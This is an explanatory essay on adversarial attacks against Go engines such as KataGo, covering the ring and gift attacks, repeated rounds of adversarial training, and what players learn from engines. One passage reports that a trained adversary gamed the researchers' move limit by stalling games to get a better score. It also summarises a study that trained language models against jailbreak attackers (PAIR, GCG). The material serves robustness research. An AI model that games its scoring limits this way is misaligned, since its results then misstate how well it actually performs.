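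Some theory supported the first group. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. This line of research goes back to George Brown's work in 1951.

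In Brown's method, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a long run of rock makes paper the best reply, and once paper is common enough, scissors becomes best. Over time, the three choices approach equal shares, and no opponent can gain an advantage over a player who mixes them equally. Averaging is essential because a player who answers only the opponent's latest choice cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back without becoming harder to beat.

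According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real-world games such as Go become increasingly transitive as skill rises. Self-play might then cycle through strategies early in training, but comparisons involving an engine as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. If so, an engine that kept improving against itself should also have become harder for other opponents to beat.

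The convergence result does not cover KataGo, because KataGo never computes the best reply among all possible strategies. Its training only moves the network towards what its search finds in its own games. To discover the cyclic attack, a player would have to play dozens of moves to surround a group that the network evaluates as safe. Both sides use the same network in self-play, so this evaluation gives one side little reason to attack the group and the other little reason to defend it. The adversary had its own network and learned from games it won, so it didn't share this misjudgment.

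The transitivity argument has a different problem. Results among strong players may well be mostly transitive, but an attacker needs only one exception and can search for it without becoming a strong player, as the adversary did. Wang and colleagues' result is evidence against the hope that non-transitivity disappears at the highest levels of skill, though it is weak evidence about how engines and professionals compare.

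A participant in the LessWrong discussion used a hypothetical example to argue that a flaw in self-play and a blind spot in the network itself are compatible explanations. Suppose a network cannot recognize rings in general, but can learn to avoid them in the top left corner after losing there. The attacker then moves to the top right, the network learns to avoid rings there and forgets the first lesson, and so on around the board. Each new version beats the previous attack but is no safer overall.

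### The dispute over "superhuman"

The argument against calling Go engines superhuman is that people can't beat a superhuman engine, and Pelrine beat a top engine in 14 of 15 games. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws this conclusion for all Go engines. It originally described Go as having been "solved" and no longer being so. The author changed the title after readers objected that a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-size Go.

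A claim about every engine needs evidence from engines besides KataGo. One participant in the discussion at first thought the attack did not work on other engines, because the adversary had won few games against Leela Zero. He withdrew the objection after Tony Wang described Pelrine's win against Leela Zero and the positions that Golaxy and FineArt misjudged.

The same participant also objected that a human had not really beaten KataGo alone, because a program had found the strategy, using 7 to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The post's author compared this to chess preparation. If he used a computer to study the games of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, and it found a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings, he would still be the one who won the game. Whatever a player learns beforehand has to be compact enough to remember and general enough to apply in new positions,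 and people normally call such knowledge strategy.

The objector answered that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable whether that person had beaten him. The author agreed that some tricks would not count, such as a sequence of moves that gave Carlsen a stroke. But he doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit in the way the adversary exploits KataGo.

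This last point seems to be the strongest for the author's side. Opening preparation usually gives an advantage that a strong player still has to convert into a win, and a champion who loses to a prepared line can study it and avoid it next time. Pelrine captured a ring in all 15 games against JBXKata005. An engine with fixed weights cannot learn from a defeat, so a person who knows the attack can repeat it until the developers release a new version.

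The other side holds that "superhuman" describes how an engine performs against people who try to win by playing good Go. On this view, Pelrine's results do not diminish KataGo's record, because he gave up normal play to exploit a particular error. In a July 2024 Nature news story, reprinted as Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave said he had wrestled with the question and his team had started to say "typically superhuman". In the same story, Wu described strong Go engines as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

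A simple calculation shows how little the attack changes an average. Suppose an engine scores 98% against the best professionals in ordinary games, the figure that Wang and colleagues' ratings imply for KataGo at 512 visits. Suppose also that a share $\varepsilon$ of its opponents know the attack and hold it to one win in 15. Its overall score is then

$$0.98\,(1-\varepsilon) + \tfrac{1}{15}\,\varepsilon$$

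If one opponent in a hundred uses the attack, the engine's score falls from 98% to about 97%. It drops below 50% only when more than half of opponents use it. Someone looking at the engine's overall results could easily miss the weakness, and everyone did before 2022, when effectively no opponents used the attack.

Both sides accept the same results, so whether to call KataGo superhuman depends on what someone wants to know. A player who wants a strong opponent or advice on an ordinary opening can rely on its average performance. Someone who has to trust the engine against an opponent looking for its mistakes needs to consider its worst-case performance, which fell short of a competent amateur's. To be superhuman in that stricter sense, KataGo would have to withstand both the cyclic attack and any other attack a newly trained adversary found.

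## Attempts to repair the weakness

### Training on known rings

In mid-December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo to handle rings. He picked out positions from the cyclic-adversary's training games in which the attack was already under way. KataGo's public training run then started about 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions.

In a message that Wang and colleagues reprint, Wu wrote that he had spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that looked false but were real. A network trained only on rings that die could learn to predict that every ring dies. If some of the rings survive, it has to take their liberties and eyes into account to predict the result. The examples made up only a small share of games, and Wu did not know whether they would have any effect.

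The new training made the adversary that had supplied the positions much less effective. That program had won all 50 test games against the last network without the training, with KataGo using 200 visits per move. Against a network from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games at the higher setting, the true win rate there could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

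This suggests that KataGo had learned to judge certain arrangements of stones rather than rings in general. Wu's positions came from a single adversary, which tended to form rings in particular places and shapes. A network can predict those games correctly by recognizing these arrangements and adjusting its evaluation of them, while still misjudging other rings. The training data didn't penalize those errors, because self-play still rarely produced the other rings. The adversary had also specialized. After the fine-tuning, its win rate against the original 2022 network at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

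The new training did increase the compute needed for the attack. The original adversary had reached a 94% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days of training from random weights. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated, by extrapolating from the fine-tuning run, that passing 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

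Wu made a modest claim in the title of a 2023 Reddit post, which Tseng and colleagues cite: "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". He kept adding positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share of self-play games that started from those positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

### What would count as a repair

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested this defense on later networks and built two defenses of their own. They published the results in 2024 and again in 2025 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Since no engine plays perfectly, they first proposed three standards for what a repaired engine should be able to do.

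"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" defines an engine as human-robust if it does not lose games through blunders that a person would avoid. The test is a thought experiment in which an all-knowing observer can hand a few of the engine's decisions to an ordinary competent player. The engine fails if that player would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Because the observer chooses the moment, the player does not have to notice the danger in advance, but still has to find the right move unaided.

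The second standard is how much computing power an attacker needs. For an engine $\pi$ it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) \quad\text{such that}\quad P(\pi_{\text{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi) \ge 1-p$$

where $C$ is the compute it takes to train the adversary, and the adversary may use no more compute per move than the engine. With $p = 0.5$, the answer can never exceed the engine's own training compute, because a copy of the engine wins half its games against it. Each successful attack lowers this ceiling. Nobody can prove a lower limit, since that would require trying every possible way of training an attacker.

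The third standard is how much extra search helps an engine under attack. As a benchmark, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly KataGo improves against a copy of itself when it gets more visits and the copy does not. An engine that improves more slowly than this against an adversary is not using the extra search well. All of the defended engines they tested fell short of the benchmark against their strongest adversaries.

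### The gift attack

The researchers first targeted the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had received more than three times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. To encourage a new kind of attack, they started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings. The resulting gift-adversary beat the December network in 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate the network becomes superhuman.

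This attack uses a shape that Tseng and colleagues call "sending-two-returning-one" and FAR AI's web page *Positional adversarial training* calls "sending-two-receiving-one". The attack involves no ring. Suppose KataGo, as White, has a stone on the middle of three points in a row, with the other two empty. White adds a stone at one end. Black plays at the other end and captures both white stones. White can then normally play in the middle again and capture the single black stone.

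That last move would return the board to its position before White added the second stone. The basic ko rule allows it, because that rule applies only to the immediate recapture of one stone by another. Many rulesets also have a superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, and the version used in these games prevents White from recapturing. The adversary sets up the exchange next to one of its dead groups, so that the group comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture.

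KataGo had nothing to gain by starting this exchange. It had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid. Even without superko, giving up two stones to get one back would not have helped here. A human player could avoid the loss by not offering the stones.

The gift attack becomes much less effective when its target uses more than about 1,000 visits of search. It won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits, more likely because the adversary had learned to steer only the later network into the gift positions than because later training had created the weakness. Wu found that older networks misjudged those positions too.

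During training, the adversary had also learned to exploit the researchers' limit of 900 moves per game, after which the program scored whatever was on the board. The adversary prolonged ko fights until it reached the limit, perhaps because an unfinished position could give it a better score than the finished game would. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers first counted such games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then as worse than any ordinary loss, which reduced it to zero.

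Pelrine could carry out the gift attack by hand against the December network without search, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He and his colleagues suggest that the attack needs a delicate balance, in which KataGo explores the area enough to play the gift there but not enough to discover what happens two moves later. The adversary can achieve this balance by consulting KataGo's network, which a person cannot do.

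### New rings against newer networks

The December 2023 network was still vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that Wang's team had fine-tuned and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, switching its opponent to KataGo's latest network as new ones came out. The adversary then beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In its summary, *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI interprets these results to mean that the newer network is harder to attack but that its defenses are incomplete.

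This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied it. The researchers suspect that Wu's positions had ruled out many other options. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to imitate the attack against KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have led KataGo's search away from the danger. KataGo made the same mistake with 4,096 visits.

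In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift-adversary had gone from winning 91% of its games at 512 visits to losing all 200, and the newer ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. This repair also worked faster than the one begun in December 2022.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the May 2024 network, again starting from the adversary of Wang's team. After another 293 GPU-days of training, the new adversary won 75% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a longer and larger ring than the earlier ones. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against deeper search required too much computation.

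That amount of compute is less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 GPU-days the researchers estimate for the May 2024 network. It also makes the earlier forecast of 10,000 GPU-days look much too high, although the comparison is inexact because the two networks differ in design. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the researchers had changed the victim's settings during training to match those used in the tests. Another is luck, since they think the previous adversary had settled on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

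The larger ring was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine tried it against the December 2023 network and won on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. He had to make the inner group large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so KataGo could not save the ring by capturing one of them.

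### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu used few ring positions to preserve KataGo's strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of that strength, and for their second defense they had KataGo play 18% of its training games against an adversary. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic-adversary. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned KataGo until it stopped improving against the current adversary, then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved KataGo.

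With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, but it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries were very weak at ordinary Go. With 4 visits, it kept losing to known attacks. The training made it only slightly weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits, the final network was about 107 Elo points below the original and still far stronger than any human.

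The researchers trained the ninth adversary against the final network but did not let KataGo train against it. The adversary beat that network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against.

All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mostly in what they put inside the ring. One built a very large inner group and another a small living one. Some first enclosed territory, then let KataGo enter it and cut off the inner group. Two of the later ones used kos, and the last ended up with a small diamond shape. These differences hardly matter to human players, because someone who knows how to answer one of these attacks can answer them all.

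KataGo retained its defenses against earlier attacks, unlike the hypothetical network from the LessWrong discussion that learned to avoid rings in one corner at a time. With at least 16 visits, each new version generally beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones, probably because the games from every earlier round stayed in its training data. But it still did not learn what the ring attacks had in common.

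The experiment may understate what this method could achieve, because finding new attacks took so much compute. The nine rounds of attack used 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 used for the nine rounds of defense. To save compute, the researchers trained the adversaries of rounds five to eight only against KataGo with 64 visits or fewer. Several of these adversaries played poorly against KataGo when it searched more, and the researchers doubt that defending against such weak attacks taught it much.

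A defender also has to cope with attackers it did not face in training. To test this, the researchers trained another adversary against the final network. They started from the same early version they had used for the gift attack and gave the adversary no access to the networks from the rounds in between. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits. They call it the atari-adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari.

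This adversary uses bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other and the pairs connect. FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one game in which KataGo forms such joints at moves 24, 28 and 52, and they become part of a large ring by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring and finally threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects it as usual, but this fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones in atari.

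This closely resembles how the original adversary won at 220 million training steps, before it used rings, when KataGo also lost by connecting instead of capturing. Search is an effective defense against the atari-adversary, which won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. A third new adversary, which starts by passing several times, won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The adversaries in these tests used 600 visits per move against a 512-visit opponent, but this advantage in search does not fully explain their wins. With only 64 visits, the gift-adversary, the atari-adversary and the one that passes still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and without any search they won between 13% and 29%. The low win rates at 4,096 visits do not prove that the network is safe at that level. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly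 found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the ninth adversary shows that the final network has weaknesses at 4,096 visits.

### Replacing the convolutional network

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues built an engine around a vision transformer to test Wu's suggestion that convolution caused the weakness. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, and each patch can draw directly on information from every other. They kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general method of self-play, and trained the engine only on its own games.

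The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of compute. The researchers estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move and passed them at 65,536. It rose to ninth place on the Go server KGS, and it won two of three games against professionals. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, beat it by playing the flying dagger opening. The transformer had not trained on the positions that KataGo's developers had added for this opening. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the opening and lost.

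The original cyclic-adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% against the transformer at 65,536 visits, where the engine should have been superhuman. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by copying this attack, which he found the easiest of those he copied in the study.

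To test whether a 16-layer network was too shallow to follow a long ring, the researchers tried an 11 by 11 board, where rings have to be smaller. In one position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the intact ring correctly. A moderately deeper network therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem, though the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper one would.

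For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both engines became more vulnerable to the original adversary as their ordinary play improved. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may have a slight advantage. Tseng and colleagues also mention a separate project that combined the two designs. The resulting network was more resistant but still evaluated some ring positions incorrectly.

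The experiment does not show whether self-play causes the weakness, because both engines were trained by self-play. Testing this would require attacking a comparably strong engine trained another way.

### What attackers and defenders spent

The table compares the estimated training compute in V100 GPU-days. Each attacker's figure includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary it started from. The figure for the nine-round network includes the compute used to train the adversaries it trained against.

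| Network under attack | Its training | Attack | Attacker's training | Share | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | ring, moved to the side | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | ring, fixed inner shape | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | large, long ring | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
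| Nine-round network | 28,296 | ring, small diamond inside | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round network | 28,296 | atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 563 | small groups inside the ring | 2,632 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues' compute estimates for KataGo are higher than those of Wang's team because they account for the deeper search in KataGo's public training run. Tseng's team estimates that the original cyclic-adversary used about 10% as much compute as its victim, rather than 14%.

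The attacker's total compute exceeds the victim's only for the transformer, mainly because the victim's training was so short. Someone who already had the original adversary would have needed only the 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning. The other attacks would likewise have needed only their fine-tuning. Because the original adversary is now available, the totals overstate the compute the next attacker would need.

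On these figures, both training defenses made KataGo harder to beat at deep search. The original adversary won 72% of its games against KataGo at ten million visits, whereas none of the attacks on the trained networks won more than 56% at 65,536 visits. However, no defense met the human standard. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur who took over at the right moment would almost always avoid the loss. Against the ring attacks in their examples, capturing the inner group was enough, and that group had few liberties and no way to escape.

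### Routes to a fuller repair

Defending against a known attack takes little compute, so one possible repair is to train an engine on so many attacks that few new ones remain. Tseng and colleagues think this could work if researchers found a faster way to produce varied attacks. Some methods outside Go don't require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the compute-intensive attack on KataGo with MADRID, which directly searches for situations that a program handles badly. Such a search might supply useful training positions, but in Go an opponent would also have to be able to bring those positions about.

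The other route is to make an engine learn more from each attack. Tseng and colleagues say current training methods do not do this, since both the May 2024 network and the nine-round network had been trained on many kinds of ring and still misjudged new ones. A method that did would need fewer examples, which matters because no one can list every possible ring in advance.

Self-play training could also change. With policy-space response oracles, a method from game theory, a program trains against a growing collection of strategies instead of only its current self. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses another method that aims for an equilibrium no opponent can exploit. A Go program trained with either method might encounter the cyclic attack and learn to resist it, but nobody has shown this for a top Go engine. Developers could also keep updating the engine while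 people use it, so that an attacker can no longer practice against a fixed opponent.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues thought that much more training on ring positions might be enough to fix the weakness. But a year later, Tseng and colleagues concluded that a robust Go engine would probably need significant design changes. KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year and a half by July 2024, when Wu made his remark to *Nature* about worst cases.

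### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their modified program. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published either a new attack on the larger networks or any later ones, or an independent test showing that they withstand one.

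KataGo's release notes do not settle the question. They list a new way of generating training data as the main change in version 1.16.0, from April 2025. The following month, the training site stopped accepting games from older versions so that all contributors would use the newest data format, the project announced. The heading for version 1.16.4, from October 2025, lists only an experimental store of past evaluations and bug fixes. The project described version 1.16.5, from May 2026, as a collection of bug fixes with better support for Macs. None of these headings mentions a repair for rings.

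Getting stronger at ordinary play does not show that the weakness has been repaired either. The May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the one from December 2023 and had trained on more ring positions, yet a new adversary beat it more often and after less fine-tuning. A lack of published attacks since then may only mean that nobody has tried, because an attempt requires hundreds of GPU-days and a specially modified program.

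KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026, so the older tests are less reliable evidence of how it plays now. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat was small and had been trained only briefly, without ring positions. KataGo's new networks come from a much longer training run that has included ring positions since 2022, so they may resist the attack better. But the convolutional networks from that run were also trained on ring positions, and they still lost to new ring attacks.

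A bot on a Go server benefits from improvements in KataGo's training only when its operator installs a newer network. A bot that still runs a network from before December 2022 has none of the protection described here. Golaxy and FineArt, two of the other engines known to misjudge rings, are closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect their training. They would have to test each new release by playing against it or entering ring positions.

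### What the failures suggest outside Go

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be one of the easier places to build a system without such weaknesses. KataGo plays far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the developers knew exactly which attack they had to stop. Language models and self-driving cars must handle much more varied input and are often less capable than people. The researchers argue that if repairs fail even in Go, they will probably be harder in such systems, and that making a system more capable will not be enough by itself.

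Other parts of machine learning have a similar history. *Position* (2025), a paper about security guarantees for machine-learning models, describes a cycle in which developers defend against one attack and researchers then find another. Training on adversarial examples stopped attacks that altered an image in a single step, so attackers began making the change in several steps. A later defense countered those attacks, and researchers broke it too.

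A recent experiment with language models resembles the nine rounds in Go more closely. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports training two models against each other, with an attacker writing prompts meant to make a defender produce harmful answers. The researchers then tested the defender with established attack methods that adapt their prompts to it. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% against the original model to 7.2%, and GCG's fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training had focused on prompts that people can read, such as those PAIR writes. As in Go, training against an attacker gave real but partial protection, which was weaker against a kind of attack that had not been its focus.

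Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and recommend testing strong programs in other games. This is plausible because every engine in these studies learned much as AlphaZero did, from games against itself. If self-play is the main cause, systems that learn mostly from human data might not share this weakness. Go also lets an attacker spend a hundred moves preparing a single capture that decides the game. In addition, the researchers could practice against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked.

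The objection matters for the prediction that other systems will be even harder to repair, but it does not affect the results for Go itself. The prediction assumes that Go is a favorable case. The game's fixed rules and narrow range of moves are favorable, but an engine that has learned only by playing itself may not be.

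## How players use engine advice and when they check it

Go players use engines mainly for study, to find out which of their moves were mistakes and what they could have played instead. The cyclic attack matters to them only if the engine misjudgment it exploits also makes this advice unreliable.

### Studying with an engine

Professionals used to study by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with one another. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that this changed completely after AlphaGo, and that engines now serve as tutors. A player steps through a game record, and at each move the program shows the estimated winning chances, how much the move lowered them, and the predicted continuation. The player can also enter a different move and see the reply. KataGo adds an estimated score and a map of who will probably own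 each point.

Amateurs have the same tools. AI Sensei's comparison of review programs lists KaTrain, Lizzie and Sabaki as free desktop programs that need a graphics processor. The company's own service runs in a browser, with deeper analysis on paid plans. Its recommendations need some caution because it is comparing itself with rivals, but the difference in depth is real. An engine relies mostly on its network's immediate evaluation when it has few visits.

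The winning percentage is easy to misread. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player known as tuesdaybornwhale reports that on an empty board a home engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with 6.5. One point is therefore worth 16 percentage points at the start of a game, but a one-point mistake hardly changes the figure once one side is far ahead. A sharp early drop in a review or on a commentary's graph may thus reflect a very small error. The estimated score gives a better idea of the error's size, although a participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, warned that KataGo's score estimates are not very reliable when the difference is extreme.

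Players also memorize engine-approved joseki. *How should we learn from the AI?* (antti, 2020), a teaching guide, describes expertise as a large collection of small skills, such as knowing a particular joseki or when and how to check a ladder. An engine's preferred move adds to this collection only if the player can use it again. Commenters on the LessWrong post *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* disagreed about how to learn moves this well. One recommended finishing a game without help and then comparing each move with the engine's suggestion. Another replied that a move can seem obvious once the engine has shown it, even though the player still could not find it alone, just as checking a proof is easier than constructing one.

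Human teachers can also notice habits that a move-by-move review misses. A participant in the forum discussion *AI in the field of Go* recalled a teacher recognizing a student's recurring bad habit from earlier games. The standard review treats each game separately, so students have to spot such habits themselves.

### Measured changes in professional play

Shin, Kim and Kim measured how far professionals' moves fell short of an engine's. For move $k$, their "Human-AI Gap" is

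$$\Delta_k = V(s_{\text{AI}}) - V(s_{\text{human}})$$

where $V$ is the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances, $s_{\text{AI}}$ is the position after the engine's preferred move, and $s_{\text{human}}$ is the position after the move actually played. They used Leela Zero to evaluate about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap was 3.49 percentage points and the median 1.68.

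They also tested the measure on a professional who had admitted to using an engine in an online tournament game. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 points in her 51 other games. This suggests that the measure responds to the quality of play, at least as rated by an engine.

The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became publicly available and other engines and study tools followed. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone, and more once they could see an engine's evaluations and expected continuations. A simpler explanation for the timing could also be that players needed more than a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. However, players who could not use the engines during military service showed no improvement.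 This suggests that access mattered, though military service may also have interrupted their ordinary training.

The improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the curves from before and after the engines' release overlapped. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found that professionals played better after the first public release of a strong engine. They analyzed 750,990 moves from 25,033 games by 1,242 professionals, which is exactly 30 moves per game, so their evidence covers only a small part of each game.

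In a later, larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game, because the earlier work had found learning concentrated there. Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the win probabilities of KataGo's choice and the player's move, so a move as good as KataGo's scores 100. After allowing for differences between players, they found that decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

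Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Such moves tend to come later as the database grows, because more sequences are already known, but they began to come earlier once superhuman engines existed. Before the engines, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which left new moves only about 0.09 points behind. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

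### Memory or understanding

Memorizing engine moves could have raised professionals' scores without improving their understanding of the game, so Shin and colleagues tested whether it explained the rise. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had also improved. So had moves made immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, and moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Adding 600,000 engine moves to the database, as if players had already seen them before 2016, hardly changed the trend in novelty.

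tuesdaybornwhale rejects these tests because Go players do not memorize whole-board positions. They memorize joseki in separate corners, which can combine into a new position while every part remains familiar. The critic gives one of their own practice games as an example. It left an online database of 80,000 games at move 7, but up to move 36 neither player had made a move they had not memorized in its local context. Early in a game, more than ten moves are often about equally good, so an opponent who avoids KataGo's first choice may still be playing something familiar.

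On this reading, professionals have learned only KataGo's openings. The critic says a typical tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that decisions after that matter more. If so, the lack of improvement after move 60 would mean that engines have barely affected human play.

The argument about local memory is convincing, and it weakens the tests that rely on new whole-board positions. But the middle game may still have improved, and the measure could hide it. If both players now handle the opening better, more games may still be close at move 60, and a one-point mistake reduces a player's winning chances more in a close game than when one side is already ahead. Professionals could therefore lose fewer points per move than before and still show the same gap in winning chances. Measuring mistakes in points would be a fairer test. The opening improvement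 is still better play even if it came from memory, but it gives no advantage against an opponent who has memorized the same moves.

All these studies treat engines as the standard, though both KataGo and Leela Zero misjudge rings. This should hardly affect the results, which are averages over millions of moves, because rings are very rare in ordinary games.

### More complicated middle games

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues reported a different kind of change in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026). They measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on other parts, a property they call strategic tension.

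For each position, their program takes KataGo's ownership map and divides the board into chains and contested empty areas. It then adds a stone at a random empty point and records how the predicted ownership changes. After repeating this with several different stones, it links chains with other chains and with contested areas. The weight of a link between $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

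The first factor reduces the weight as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, with a length scale $L_0$ that shrinks as the board fills. $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the changes in predicted ownership, and the bar denotes the average over the added stones. The $E$ terms depend on the liberties of the chains and the size of the contested areas. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these weights, and it grows when many parts are linked at once. For example, if every pair of chains is linked with the same weight $w$, the tension is $w$ for two chains, $2w$ for three and $3w$ for four.

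The researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves for professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. This total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. A straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between periods, but it is fitted to only twelve points.

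The rise therefore began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. These programs are a weak explanation for the rise, because no program beat a top professional on even terms until much later, and professionals had little reason to copy weaker players. Something else may have started the trend, and stronger engines may have added to it after 2016.

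Higher tension does not mean better play. Games between 18-kyu players produced more tension than random moves, which produced more than professional games. Among human players, tension fell as rank rose. To tell these cases apart, the researchers also counted captured stones and measured the distance between successive moves. On these two measures, modern professionals were closer to KataGo and Leela Zero than earlier professionals were, mainly because their games contained more captures.

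In balanced positions, professionals made mistakes that lost more than three points at a steadily rising rate through the late middle game, while the engines' rate seemed to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues infer that people have learned to play more complicated positions but still handle them less easily than engines do. The study adds to the dispute over the middle game because tension peaks well after move 60 and is higher in games played since 2016. Professionals seem to play that part of the game differently now, but the study does not show that they play it better.

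### Reactions to the discovery

The data from Shin, Choi and their colleagues end before the cyclic attack became known. Cerioli and colleagues' data continue to 2026, but none of these researchers asked players how much they trusted engines. Forum posts give some idea of individual reactions, though people who post about the attack may not be typical.

One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* was happy to keep using a small KataGo network installed in February 2020. The user estimated that it found 95 to 99% of their mistakes with fewer than ten visits, and said they had never come across positions like those in the thread. The percentage is only an impression, because the user would have needed a better judge to identify the mistakes KataGo missed. The report of never meeting such positions is more reliable, and it fits how rarely large rings occur.

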